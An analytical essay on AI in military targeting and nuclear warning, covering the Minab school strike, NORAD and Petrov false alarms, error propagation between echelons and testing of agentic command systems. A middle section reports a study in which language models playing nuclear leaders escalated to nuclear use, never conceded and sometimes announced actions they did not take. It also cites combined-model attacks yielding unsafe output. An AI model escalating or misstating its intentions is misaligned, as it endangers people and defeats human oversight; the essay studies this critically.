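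If the number of targets rises tenfold and the number of reviewers stays the same, a team that spent five hours on each of 100 targets can spend only half an hour on each of 1,000. The United States sent in more analysts to vet targets during the war, according to the Washington Post, but three people familiar with the process told the paper that older targets may not have received updated vetting.

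A shortage of time on the day is a weak excuse in the case of the school, because a building doesn't move. The Israeli army has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites and compiling lists before the war. A force could therefore do the slow part of reviewing fixed targets in peacetime and check only for recent changes once the fighting starts.

Reviewers could also begin with the oldest entries. If 300 of the 1,000 targets had no recent image on file, spending half an hour on each of those would take 150 hours, or one shift for 19 people. Software is well suited to listing them because it only has to compare dates. An entry's age should be judged by the fact most likely to have changed. A building's position stays correct for decades, but its use can change within a year, so a force could give the two facts separate expiry dates.

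### What a reviewer needs besides time

Giving a reviewer more time achieves little if she has no other evidence to look at. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 10 that are wrong because the database is out of date. A reviewer who compares the list with the database will find that every item matches and approve the 10 wrong ones. A second reviewer or a general will do the same if they check only the same database. Now suppose the reviewer has to examine a recent image of each target from another source, and she recognises 8 of the 10 errors. She will also wrongly doubt some valid targets, and if she doubts 2 percent of the 990, she will hold up about 20.

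An effective review causes those 20 delays, and a commander may reasonably object to them, since a missile launcher that survives until tomorrow can fire tonight. For most fixed sites, a delay does little harm. If the review confirms that a target is a warehouse, the force can strike it a day later, but it can't undo an attack on a school. A force could therefore suspend a strike on a fixed target over a single doubt until someone resolves it, and require stronger grounds for doubt before suspending a strike on a launcher that is about to move.

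Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's early work on AI in warfare, told the Post that giving the software current and accurate data had always been the biggest challenge, and that catching mistakes is what targeting staff "are paid to do". At Minab, some of the missing evidence was apparently already in the American intelligence system. A modest piece of automation could have helped. Whenever anyone records a new observation about a place, software could suspend any targets at the same coordinates until a person has read the note.

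This approach would let software hold back a target but leave it to people to release one. If the software makes a mistake, the result is usually a delay. An enemy who knew of the rule could still exploit it by painting a playground beside an ammunition store, so the software should send the case to an analyst rather than delete the target.

Reviewers also need authority to stop a strike, and that authority has to belong to the people who examine the evidence. In the American system, a very senior officer gives the approval, while the person most likely to recognise a school is an analyst several ranks below. Requiring a still higher officer to sign would show that the decision is important, but the person signing would be even further removed from the analyst who studies the image. It would be more useful if an analyst's written objection automatically removed the target from the list. The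 commander could still restore it, but would have to give a reason in writing.

Kaine's letter asks the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what happens when they do. Good procedures may still fail if using them harms analysts' careers. Cohen cites the DIA, whose analysts contradicted President Trump in 2025 by judging that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The White House was furious, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. One of Cohen's sources said that after Minab, senior leaders didn't want a repeat of that episode.

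Software warnings also need some authority. If most of the database is old, a warning that anyone can dismiss with a click will appear on nearly every target, and staff will learn to ignore it. The share of Iranian targets that had such warnings isn't known. If it was a few percent, the commanders ignored useful advice. If it was most of them, the commanders could not responsibly use the database at that speed, and their alternative was to attack fewer targets on the first day.

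A force also needs a record of what its reviewers refuse. If reviewers approve 1,000 targets out of 1,000, the list may have been perfect or they may not have looked, and nobody can tell which from the count alone. One way to find out is to plant errors. Suppose trainers add 20 false targets to the list and reviewers stop 12, or 60 percent. If the same reviewers also stop 6 real errors, the list probably contained about 10, of which about 4 got through. This method will underestimate how many got through if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. A force should do this only in an exercise, or where it is certain to remove the false targets before anyone can fire at them.

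The last source of information about errors is what a force learns after a strike. American analysts normally assess damage in three phases, and in the third they study all the relevant images and other intelligence. They finished the first two phases within a week of the Minab strike. According to Cohen, nobody had ordered the third by early July, and Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see what the people involved had told the investigators. A US official replied that the independent investigation replaced the third phase and that the two could not run at the same time, but Cohen's sources disagreed. Either way, commanders outside that small group were still choosing targets in Iran without the details of how the earlier mistake had happened.

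### Are people without AI any better?

Defenders of these systems reply that unaided analysts make mistakes too, and they have a point. Stanley told the subcommittee that before Maven, intelligence analysts typically spent 16-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies. Few people could stay alert for that long. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Schogol that his forces often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts. Some of that information may have shown that a target was wrong. People, not AI, were also to blame for the stale entry at Minab, which they had failed to correct for years.

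The reply would be stronger with figures. Stanley states that advanced AI can sift large amounts of data faster than any analyst alone and "often more accurately", but he gives no data. According to Defense Department data cited by Military Times, Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60 percent of the time. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that builds partly autonomous drones, told the same outlet that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Comparing either number with human performance would require testing analysts on the same images under the same time limit. Object recognition was probably not the problem at Minab, since a perfect image classifier could have identified a "two-storey building" and left the label "factory" in place.

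A fair comparison would test software alone, analysts alone and analysts who use the software, all on the same list with known errors. The combination isn't automatically the best of the three. Suppose software misses 10 of every 100 wrong targets and an analyst misses 20. The result of combining them depends on how they divide the work:

| Arrangement | Wrong targets that get through, out of 100 |
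|---|---|
| Software alone | 10 |
| Analyst alone | 20 |
| Each checks every target separately, and either can stop it | 2 |
| The analyst checks only what the software flags, and can clear it | 28 |

In the last arrangement, the software fails to flag 10 wrong targets, and the analyst wrongly clears a fifth of the other 90, or 18. The total of 28 is worse than either would do alone, even though a human reviewed every warning. These figures are invented, and the good result of 2 assumes that the software and the analyst tend to miss different things. But the worst arrangement resembles what reportedly happened at Central Command, where staff expected Maven to flag any problem with the data and commanders could set aside the warnings they did get.

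Reviewing only the targets that the software flags is also the cheapest arrangement, because analysts look at fewer targets. A force that wants the benefit of both software and human review has to pay people to examine some of the unflagged targets too. Checking a random tenth of them would at least give a rough estimate of how many errors the software misses, and the force could then decide whether to check more.

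### What officers say and what they do

American officers seem to want human review. Paul Lushenko, who has run survey experiments with them, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the military and the public both think "there ought to be human oversight of these capabilities". He considers tools like Maven strong assets for national defence, but thinks the armed forces need guidelines on how to use them and who is accountable for misuse.

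Such views are good evidence of what officers consider legitimate. Officers would probably resist the removal of people from targeting decisions and support giving analysts a right to object. The views are much weaker evidence of what officers will do in war. Someone answering a survey doesn't have a thousand targets waiting, a superior who wants them by morning or a plan that depends on surprise. The commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings about Iranian targets might well have agreed, a month earlier, that staff should verify old intelligence before a strike.

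One case can't show how often this happens. But written procedures also seem to be a poor guide to how people behave under pressure. The Israeli protocol required senior officers to consider each attack, yet press reports described near-automatic approvals in Gaza. The best evidence would come from the systems, which could log how long a reviewer kept each file open, which images she looked at, and how often she refused or a commander overrode her. A force would have to treat these logs with care, because officers who know they are being timed may leave a file open while they do something else.

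Exercises could fill part of the gap if they gave officers a list with known errors, a deadline and an impatient superior. The organisers could give the same list to a brigade and to a theatre headquarters to learn whether more senior staffs catch more of the errors or only approve the list with more confidence.

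## Should automatic processing reach national and nuclear command?

Automatic processing reached national command half a century ago. In 1972 the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly, began linking its missile-warning systems through computers at its Colorado headquarters, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A president warned of a Soviet missile attack would have relied on those computers' processing of the sensor data. The long record of automatic missile warning at the top of the chain of command includes false alarms that led bomber crews to start their engines.

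### How a warning reaches the president

Infrared sensors on satellites can detect a missile's hot exhaust, but software has to separate it from sunlight, the aurora and other interference. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, traces the next steps from a 2011 instruction that US Strategic Command released with parts blacked out. After detecting a launch, the system uses the missile's location and direction to determine whether it threatens the United States, its forces or its allies, then notifies the command centres. NORAD's commander assesses whether North America is under attack. The president would then join an emergency conference with the defence secretary and others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

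All this has to happen quickly. The satellites that the United States introduced in the 1970s gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a missile launched from Soviet territory, and less for one fired from a submarine near the American coast. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) cites analysts' estimates that the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

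The United States requires evidence of a missile attack from two independent sensors that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, because few things can fool both. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the official name, "dual phenomenology". Sunlight reflected from a cloud may look like a missile plume to an infrared sensor, but it gives no radar echo. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, but an infrared sensor would have found no exhaust plume.

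To illustrate with invented figures, suppose two kinds of sensor each falsely report an attack in one hour out of 10,000, or about once every 14 months. If their errors are independent, both will do so in the same hour only about once in 11,000 years. But if both feed one computer that, through its own faults, falsely reports an attack once in 100,000 hours, leaders will get a false alarm about every 11 years. Adding a third kind of sensor won't change that.

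The same satellites warn regional commanders of shorter-range missiles. These missiles arrive so soon that the commanders have chosen to get reports as fast as possible and accept that more will be false. Soldiers who take shelter unnecessarily lose a few minutes, whereas a false report to the president could start a nuclear war. American forces already apply different standards to the same data at different levels of command. Hayes also writes that an operator must take two separate actions to release a report, a safeguard against accidental ones. The site commander may reduce this to one action in a crisis or war, when a false report would be most dangerous.

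### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Software that simulated a Soviet attack was testing NORAD's computers, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

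The false attack also appeared on screens at the Pentagon's command centre and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. In *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defence Secretary Harold Brown reported to President Carter that officers at both places noticed within 60 seconds that something was wrong, because they received some information directly from the sensors as well as the processed picture. The satellites were working normally and had detected none of the launches shown on NORAD's display. The radars were also working and had detected no missiles from submarines. An emergency conference one level below the president's concluded in less than six minutes that the warning was false.

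By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though without the president. Robert Gates, a White House staff member who later led the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was a minute away from calling the president when he learned that the alarm was false. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and the three phone calls in it are hard to fit into Brown's six minutes, so the details may be unreliable.

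Brown told Carter that the system had worked because people could override a computer's mistake. That is fair, but they could do so only because they had something to compare the display with. Ten generals looking only at the display would have seen the same 200 missiles. Similarly, rereading the target database would not have revealed the school in Minab.

In June 1980 a NORAD computer produced another false warning of attack. Its routine messages normally reported "000" missiles launched, but a fault replaced some of the zeros with twos, so they reported 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, then shut them down after commanders saw that the sensors showed nothing unusual. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, though Brown told Carter that NORAD couldn't get it to fail again in tests.

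The error recurred three days later. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officials dealt with it this time without calling a threat assessment conference, although some bomber crews again started their engines. In both 1979 and 1980, the false warnings came from the machines that processed or passed on the sensors' data, not from the sensors.

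Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor whose work the Archive summarises, is less reassured than Brown. He argues that officials might have launched bombers if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if relations had been much worse. A real missile test would have shown up on the sensors and made the false picture more credible. Brown himself warned Carter to expect another false alert from an unrelated malfunction.

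### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system falsely reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. The Soviet Union had just added the satellites to extend its leaders' warning time from the up to 15 minutes that radars could provide to perhaps 30, according to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of the bunker that checked the satellites' warnings that night, told the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the system rated the reliability of the alert "highest".

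He doubted the alert for several reasons. His briefings had taught him to expect a massive American attack, and five missiles seemed far too few. Radar operators told him they had detected nothing. He was also suspicious because the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checking so easily. Less than five minutes after the alarm began, he judged it false, and he reported a malfunction to army headquarters. He had to wait 23 minutes to be sure that no missiles were coming.

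Forden and colleagues think the probable cause was sunlight. The satellite, an American missile base in Montana and the sun were aligned, and high clouds may have acted as mirrors. As more clouds reflected the light, the system reported more launches. Five reports therefore provided little more evidence than one, and passing 28 checks added little if they all examined the same misleading signal.

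The radar evidence was also weaker than it sounds. Radars could detect a missile only after it had risen above the horizon, about 15 minutes later than the satellites if Forden and colleagues' warning times are right. After five minutes, the radars would probably have shown nothing even in a real attack. Requiring both kinds of sensor therefore uses up most of the extra time that the satellites provide, but a leader who acts sooner has to trust the satellites alone.

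Accounts differ on how close the false alarm came to causing war. The BBC reports that Soviet protocol called for nuclear retaliation. Chatham House describes a less direct danger, that the alarm could have led to a preliminary command to ready the chain of command for a launch order. An alert had apparently already gone automatically to the General Staff, so others besides Petrov could have stopped a mistake.

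Petrov made a good decision under pressure, but it would be hard to turn into a rule. His instructions told him to rely on the computer's output, and he put the chance that the alarm was real at about 50 percent. His best argument, that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, came from his knowledge of strategy and not from any sensor. It would have failed against an enemy who did begin with five. The Soviet Union later added a satellite that viewed the missile fields from a different angle, which was a more dependable remedy than relying on another officer to make the same judgment.

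### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Warning software has the fairly narrow job of detecting launches. Defence ministries are also exploring AI that could do the much broader job of supporting leaders' decisions in a crisis. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) points out that criticism of one kind of military AI doesn't always apply to another. For example, reckless advice from a language model isn't evidence that warning software will mistake a cloud for a missile.

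*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two early studies of language models in conflict simulations, both from 2024 and both discouraging. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that the models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. Payne objects that such studies typically use single decisions or simplified payoffs, so they can't show how players build reputations or learn about each other.

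Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both players chose at the same time. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's action with a more escalatory one and told only that player.

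The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne scored these from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. A score of 125 or more counted as nuclear signalling, such as an alert, and 450 or more as the use of tactical nuclear weapons. The table shows how often each model reached these two thresholds and two higher ones.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125+) | Tactical nuclear use (450+) | Threat of a strategic strike (850+) | Full nuclear war (1,000) |
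|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times if both sides of its game against itself count, so 7 percent is a single case. Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because simulated accidents escalated actions that Payne had scored at 725 and 950. Those actions were already extreme, but neither was a decision to start a full nuclear war.

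Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them during the tournament. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Nuclear threats rarely worked, as opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. With one, it used them every time and won 75 percent of its games against the others. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, because only certain scenarios had one. Even so, a buyer who tested such a model only in crises without a time limit might wrongly conclude that it was cautious.

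The models' forecasts failed in a similar way. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions of its opponent's action were fairly accurate, off by an average of 85 points on a scale that reaches 1,000. But near the end of some games with deadlines, Claude and Gemini predicted restraint from GPT-5.2 just before it escalated sharply. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted another threat. A leader who had seen months of good forecasts from such an adviser would have little reason to doubt a wrong one.

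These results are weak evidence about how often advice from a model would lead a real government to use nuclear weapons. The models played leaders in a game that somebody had to win, and Payne's instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable. No humans played, so there is no human rate to compare with the models' rate, and 21 games are too few for precise percentages. In a real government, people could also reject a model's advice. Still, a model whose choices change this much under a deadline is poorly suited to advise a president who has less than 10 minutes to decide.

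### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that their countries would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 quotes these words and urges other states to make similar declarations. The commitment reserves the final decision for people but does not limit the software that prepares the information for it, so a president could keep it while relying entirely on a warning that no person had checked against the sensor data.

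The American commitment is broader. In 2022, the US government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for any action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. In October 2025, an American diplomat reaffirmed this and said the United States stood by a similar commitment with Britain and France, according to a statement quoted in the online encyclopaedia article *Nuclear command and control*. Because the three countries' wording covers "informing" a decision as well as executing it, it seems to include the processing of warning data.

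It is unclear how much the promise to keep a human "in the loop" for "critical" actions requires in nuclear command, because both terms could mean many things. An operator who watches a processed display and presses a button to forward it is arguably in the loop. So were the officers at NORAD in 1979, whose display gave them no immediate sign that the attack was false. A more useful promise would require somebody to compare the processed warning with data from each kind of sensor before the warning reached the president.

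In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress also stated as policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section gives as examples the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities and the need for positive human action to carry out a president's decision. It doesn't mention warning data. A lawyer could argue that the general reference to safeguards includes it, but the examples mainly concern getting a valid order to the weapons and carrying it out.

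Human control can also coexist with a great deal of automation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter in case an American attack killed its leaders. Under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos. The officers would have taken the final step, mostly on the basis of conditions the system had detected.

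Governments that endorse human control disagree about putting it in a UN resolution. In 2025, the General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted Mexico's resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. France voted against it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, and so did the United States, according to Transcend Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*. A government can support human control and still object to a particular text, so these votes don't show that either country has abandoned its commitment.

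### What more automation could add at the top

The best argument for more automation at the top is that it might give leaders more time. Faster software can save a minute or two at most once a missile is in flight, but it could save much more before a war. Strategic Command's instruction allows for warnings that arrive hours, days or longer before an attack, probably from intelligence sources. Software that combined satellite images, intercepts and rail traffic might notice an enemy's preparations earlier than analysts could. Even one extra day would let governments talk to each other, disperse their forces and look for an innocent explanation.

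Software could also examine more evidence than a small staff can. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security*, made to the UN in October 2025, predicted that AI would improve commanders' awareness of the situation, increase confidence in arms control agreements and make the world more stable. That is an aim, and the false alarms suggest one way to pursue it. A program could continuously compare NORAD's display with the raw sensor data and flag any mismatch. In 1979, it might have reported within a second that the display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles while the radars showed none.

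In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue against relying on AI in strategic command. They worry about automation bias, and also that shared AI systems will reduce the variety of thinking that helps people recognise deception and surprise. This second objection is especially strong for nuclear warning, which depends on independent sources. If NORAD, Strategic Command and the Pentagon all used the same model to interpret satellite and radar data, agreement between their three assessments might be no more reliable than a single assessment.

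They also argue that AI systems can hide political choices. Suppose a program estimates the chance that a neighbour's troop movements are preparations for war, and alerts the government when it reaches 70 percent. Whoever set that threshold, perhaps an engineer, decided how much risk of a surprise attack to accept, and that decision belongs to a minister.

False early warnings can also be dangerous. A government that mistakes an exercise for a mobilisation may mobilise its own forces, which gives the other side a real reason for alarm. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the 1979 error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". After the 1980 alarms, reporters asked whether an American alert might set off a Soviet one and start a chain reaction. A US defence official could say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. If both countries processed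 warning signs automatically, each could have less time to notice that it was reacting to the other's mistake.

The lack of time is also partly a matter of policy. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that nothing requires a president to launch on warning, and supporters of the current American posture point out that some US nuclear forces would survive an attack. A president who is willing to wait has less need for faster software. Waiting is harder for a country whose leaders or weapons might not survive a first strike, a fear that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter.

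The risks differ by stage of processing. Automatic detection is unavoidable because nobody can watch the whole Earth for missile plumes by eye. Automatic comparison of sources seems worth adding, provided officers still receive each sensor's data directly. The program should be able to flag a warning as doubtful but not cancel it, because a mistaken cancellation could hide a real attack. Letting a program recommend a nuclear response is much harder to justify. Nobody can test such advice against real cases, and in Payne's games the models' behaviour changed most when time was short.

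## What happens when one level's output becomes the next level's data?

In a land war, a report based on one sensor may pass through four or five headquarters. Each headquarters summarises what it receives, and the next one uses the summary as its data. A soldier's guess can therefore reach the corps as a fact, even if everyone is honest and all the software works as designed. By contrast, a warning of nuclear attack passes through only a few steps on its way to the president, and the United States wants two different kinds of sensor to support it.

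### One uncertain sighting

Suppose a company's drone films something beside a river at 02:10. Trees hide most of it, and the drone moves on after four seconds. The operator thinks it may be a bridge-layer, an armoured vehicle that carries a folding bridge.

| Echelon | What it reports | What is now missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Company** | "Large vehicle under trees at 02:10, seen for four seconds. Possibly a bridge-layer, possibly a crane." | Nothing |
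| **Battalion** | "Probable bridge-layer near the southern ford early this morning." | The crane, the four seconds and the exact time |
| **Brigade** | "Bridging equipment at the southern ford." | The word "probable" and any time at all |
| **Division** | "Enemy preparing to cross in the south." | The vehicle that the conclusion depends on |
| **Corps** | "Main crossing expected in the south." | Any sign that this began with one glimpse |

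The early summaries are defensible, because a battalion condensing forty reports can't pass on how long a drone looked at each location. But the division has turned a statement about a vehicle into a statement about the enemy's plan, and perhaps nobody there knows that the first report mentioned a crane.

If the company finds the crane at noon, it will correct its own report. The correction has to reach every summary that depended on the mistake, and by then the corps may have moved its reserve south. Secrecy labels won't help, because they show who may read an item, not how sure anyone was of it.

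The same four seconds can also arrive more than once. The division's software may read the drone's feed directly while the battalion's version comes up through the brigade. Suppose the division starts with a 20 percent chance that there is a bridge-layer in the south, and a sighting like this is three times as likely if there is one as if there isn't. Counting the sighting once correctly raises the estimate to 43 percent. Counting it twice raises it to 69 percent, and three times to 87 percent, though nobody has seen anything new. The corps may then tell its drone operators to look for bridge-layers in the south, which makes them more likely to see one in the next blurred shape.

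People made this kind of mistake long before software could. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) examined an October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Most of the estimate's key judgments were overstated or lacked support in the raw reporting, according to the committee's conclusions as published by Acronym, a disarmament organisation. In a few significant instances, the committee also found "layering", in which analysts built on earlier judgments "without carrying forward the uncertainties of the underlying judgments" (quoted by OnTheIssues).

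Software could make the analysts' mistake in seconds, or avoid it by copying every caveat.

### How losses add up

The report in the example goes through four handoffs between the company and the corps. If each handoff preserves the meaning of 95 percent of items, and the losses are independent, 81 percent arrive intact (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Out of 400 items, about 74 would reach the corps with a changed meaning. For 95 percent to reach the corps intact, each handoff would have to preserve 98.7 percent.

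If the same language model writes the summaries at every level, the losses may not be independent. In the extreme case, the model distorts the same 5 percent of items each time and the other 95 percent arrive intact, which is more than would survive independent losses. But the distorted items could well be the hedged and unusual reports, which a commander may need most.

The harm from shared faults is clearer when one level checks another's work. If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of errors independently, only 4 percent get past both. If both rely on the same model and miss the same errors, 20 percent get through and the second reviewer catches nothing new. If half of each reviewer's misses come from the shared model and the rest are independent, about 11 percent get through.

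American forces are moving towards shared software. Maven Smart System has more than 100,000 users, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, wants a "golden thread" that connects sensor data with decisions, according to *Cameron Stanley* (ExecutiveGov, 2026).

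There is a good argument for one system. If the reports about Minab are right, shared storage could have brought the analyst's note about the school to the people choosing targets. But sharing the interpretation as well is dangerous, because a brigade and a corps then look at the same video through the same model. A force can connect its databases and still use different methods to interpret the data.

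### A summary in fifteen seconds

US Transportation Command (Transcom) moves troops and cargo for the other American commands, and some of its software already feeds another headquarters. In *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, Vincent (2026) interviewed the command's chief data and AI officer about tools that specialists built during the war with Iran. The specialists built about 33 tools in the first two weeks, and about half are still in use, according to *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), which summarises the interview.

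One tool used Maven's data on aircraft and cargo to summarise the past 24 hours for Transcom's commander in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken people hours. Another found and summarised State Department cables about access to bases and airspace. Transcom's data feeds also appear on the dashboard of Central Command's commander, through shared links instead of slides and emails.

A link has an advantage over a slide, which still shows Monday's figure on Wednesday. But some of the tools also filled gaps in data on fuel and on the condition of aircraft and boats, and The Vanguard USA doesn't explain whether they found the missing figures or estimated them. If a base hasn't reported its fuel, software might estimate 400,000 litres from past consumption. The people who built the tool know this is an estimate, but a planner at another headquarters who sees it beside measured figures may mistake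 it for a measurement and send aircraft there.

One official supplied all the figures about these tools, and nobody has independently confirmed the time savings. The published figures don't include an error rate, so they can't show whether the 15-second summary is as good as the one it replaced.

### Agent Network

In June 2026 the US Department of War, the administration's new name for the Defense Department, launched a project that could automate much more of the work of turning data into options for commanders. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes AI agents that continuously scan "defense intelligence and operational systems" and present commanders with options "within seconds". It doesn't name those systems or the kinds of data they hold.

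Stanley's office leads the project with the American commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. The project builds on Palantir's work for Maven and on agent-coordination software from Lumbra, a smaller company. The announcement says it will serve commanders "around the world" but does not specify echelons. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the first uses will be military decision-making and predictive targeting, and that units will get agents from a common network instead of building their own tools.

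The department states that Agent Network doesn't select or strike targets on its own and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but names no test, pass mark or date. Keeping commanders in charge doesn't determine how much uncertainty the agents must report to them. An option to attack a crossing site could depend on four seconds of video, and the commander would need to know that to judge the option.

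The promise of rigorous testing is also in tension with earlier orders. In its January strategy memo, the Department of War (2026) set the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The department also wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. It ordered officials to eliminate "blockers", including those in testing and evaluation, and created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

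The impatience is a response to slow security approvals. ExecutiveGov reports that approval to operate a system can take up to 18 months, by which time the AI model in it may be badly out of date. But a board that can waive tests could undermine a promise of rigorous testing, and the public cannot tell which tests Agent Network has passed.

### Why testing agents is hard

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, asked how much confidence current tests can justify in systems like Agent Network. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen specialists. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices, and AI agents weaken all eight. Richard and colleagues think testers could still support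 ten narrower claims if the methods mature.

| | What established tests assume | What testers might still show |
|---|---|---|
| **Specification** | Testers can bound the system's behaviour, specify its inputs and fix what it connects to | The agent is fit for one stated role; testers can spot a bad plan behind a good-looking answer; software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they take effect |
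| **Stability** | Repeated trials are comparable; evidence stays valid until a declared change; the goal stays the same | Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from noise; they can find its cause and judge whether it was justified; corrections reach everything they affect in time |
| **Combination** | Parts that work separately predict how the whole will work | Testers have tested the whole assembly; they can observe what its agents tell each other; they can trace errors; they can detect new behaviour that no single agent shows |
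| **Supervision** | An operator understands the system and has the time and authority to stop it | Not assessed |

Testers can't try every case, so they group similar ones and try a sample from each group. In one of the paper's examples, an agent proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit that is screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester might try only the harmless one.

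Memory creates a different problem in another example, where an agent keeps a naval task group's map current from one watch to the next. The agent hands over its inferences and the sensor observations without marking which is which. The new officer gets an up-to-date map but can't judge how far to trust it. The agent's accumulated notes may also change its behavior, but its version number stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test.

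Agents that pass separate tests can also fail together. Suppose three agents separately plan supplies, reconnaissance and strikes. Each plan may be sound on its own, but the plans may assume different troop positions. Staff officers would probably have found the contradiction when they talked to each other, but a coordinating program now does that work. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which attackers got unsafe output less than 3 percent of the time from either of two models alone, but 43 percent of the time by combining them. The experiment shows that testing models separately isn't enough, but the 43 percent figure doesn't predict how often a military system would fail, because the attackers chose that combination to cause harm.

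### Agents between echelons and between allies

In one of the paper's scenarios, each level of command has an agent. A coordinating program turns strategic direction into specific guidance, moves resources between units and picks out events at the lowest level that senior commanders should know about. The agents exchange summaries in ordinary language instead of a fixed format, and the program changes priorities without being asked.

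Suppose an automated system moves a division's artillery support from north to south, either because new intelligence arrived or because it misread what the commander wanted. The order looks the same in both cases, and it causes further changes at every level below. A human operations officer can make the same mistake, but would normally have to persuade somebody before the order was issued.

Richard and colleagues write that an error gains authority from each agent that relays it. Whether it grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. Testers could study this by planting known faults at one hand-over and following them through the chain. An army could plant the doubtful bridge-layer at company level in an exercise and see what the corps receives. It would have to repeat the trial many times, because results vary between runs. The paper cites a finding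 that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects too small to distinguish from this variation.

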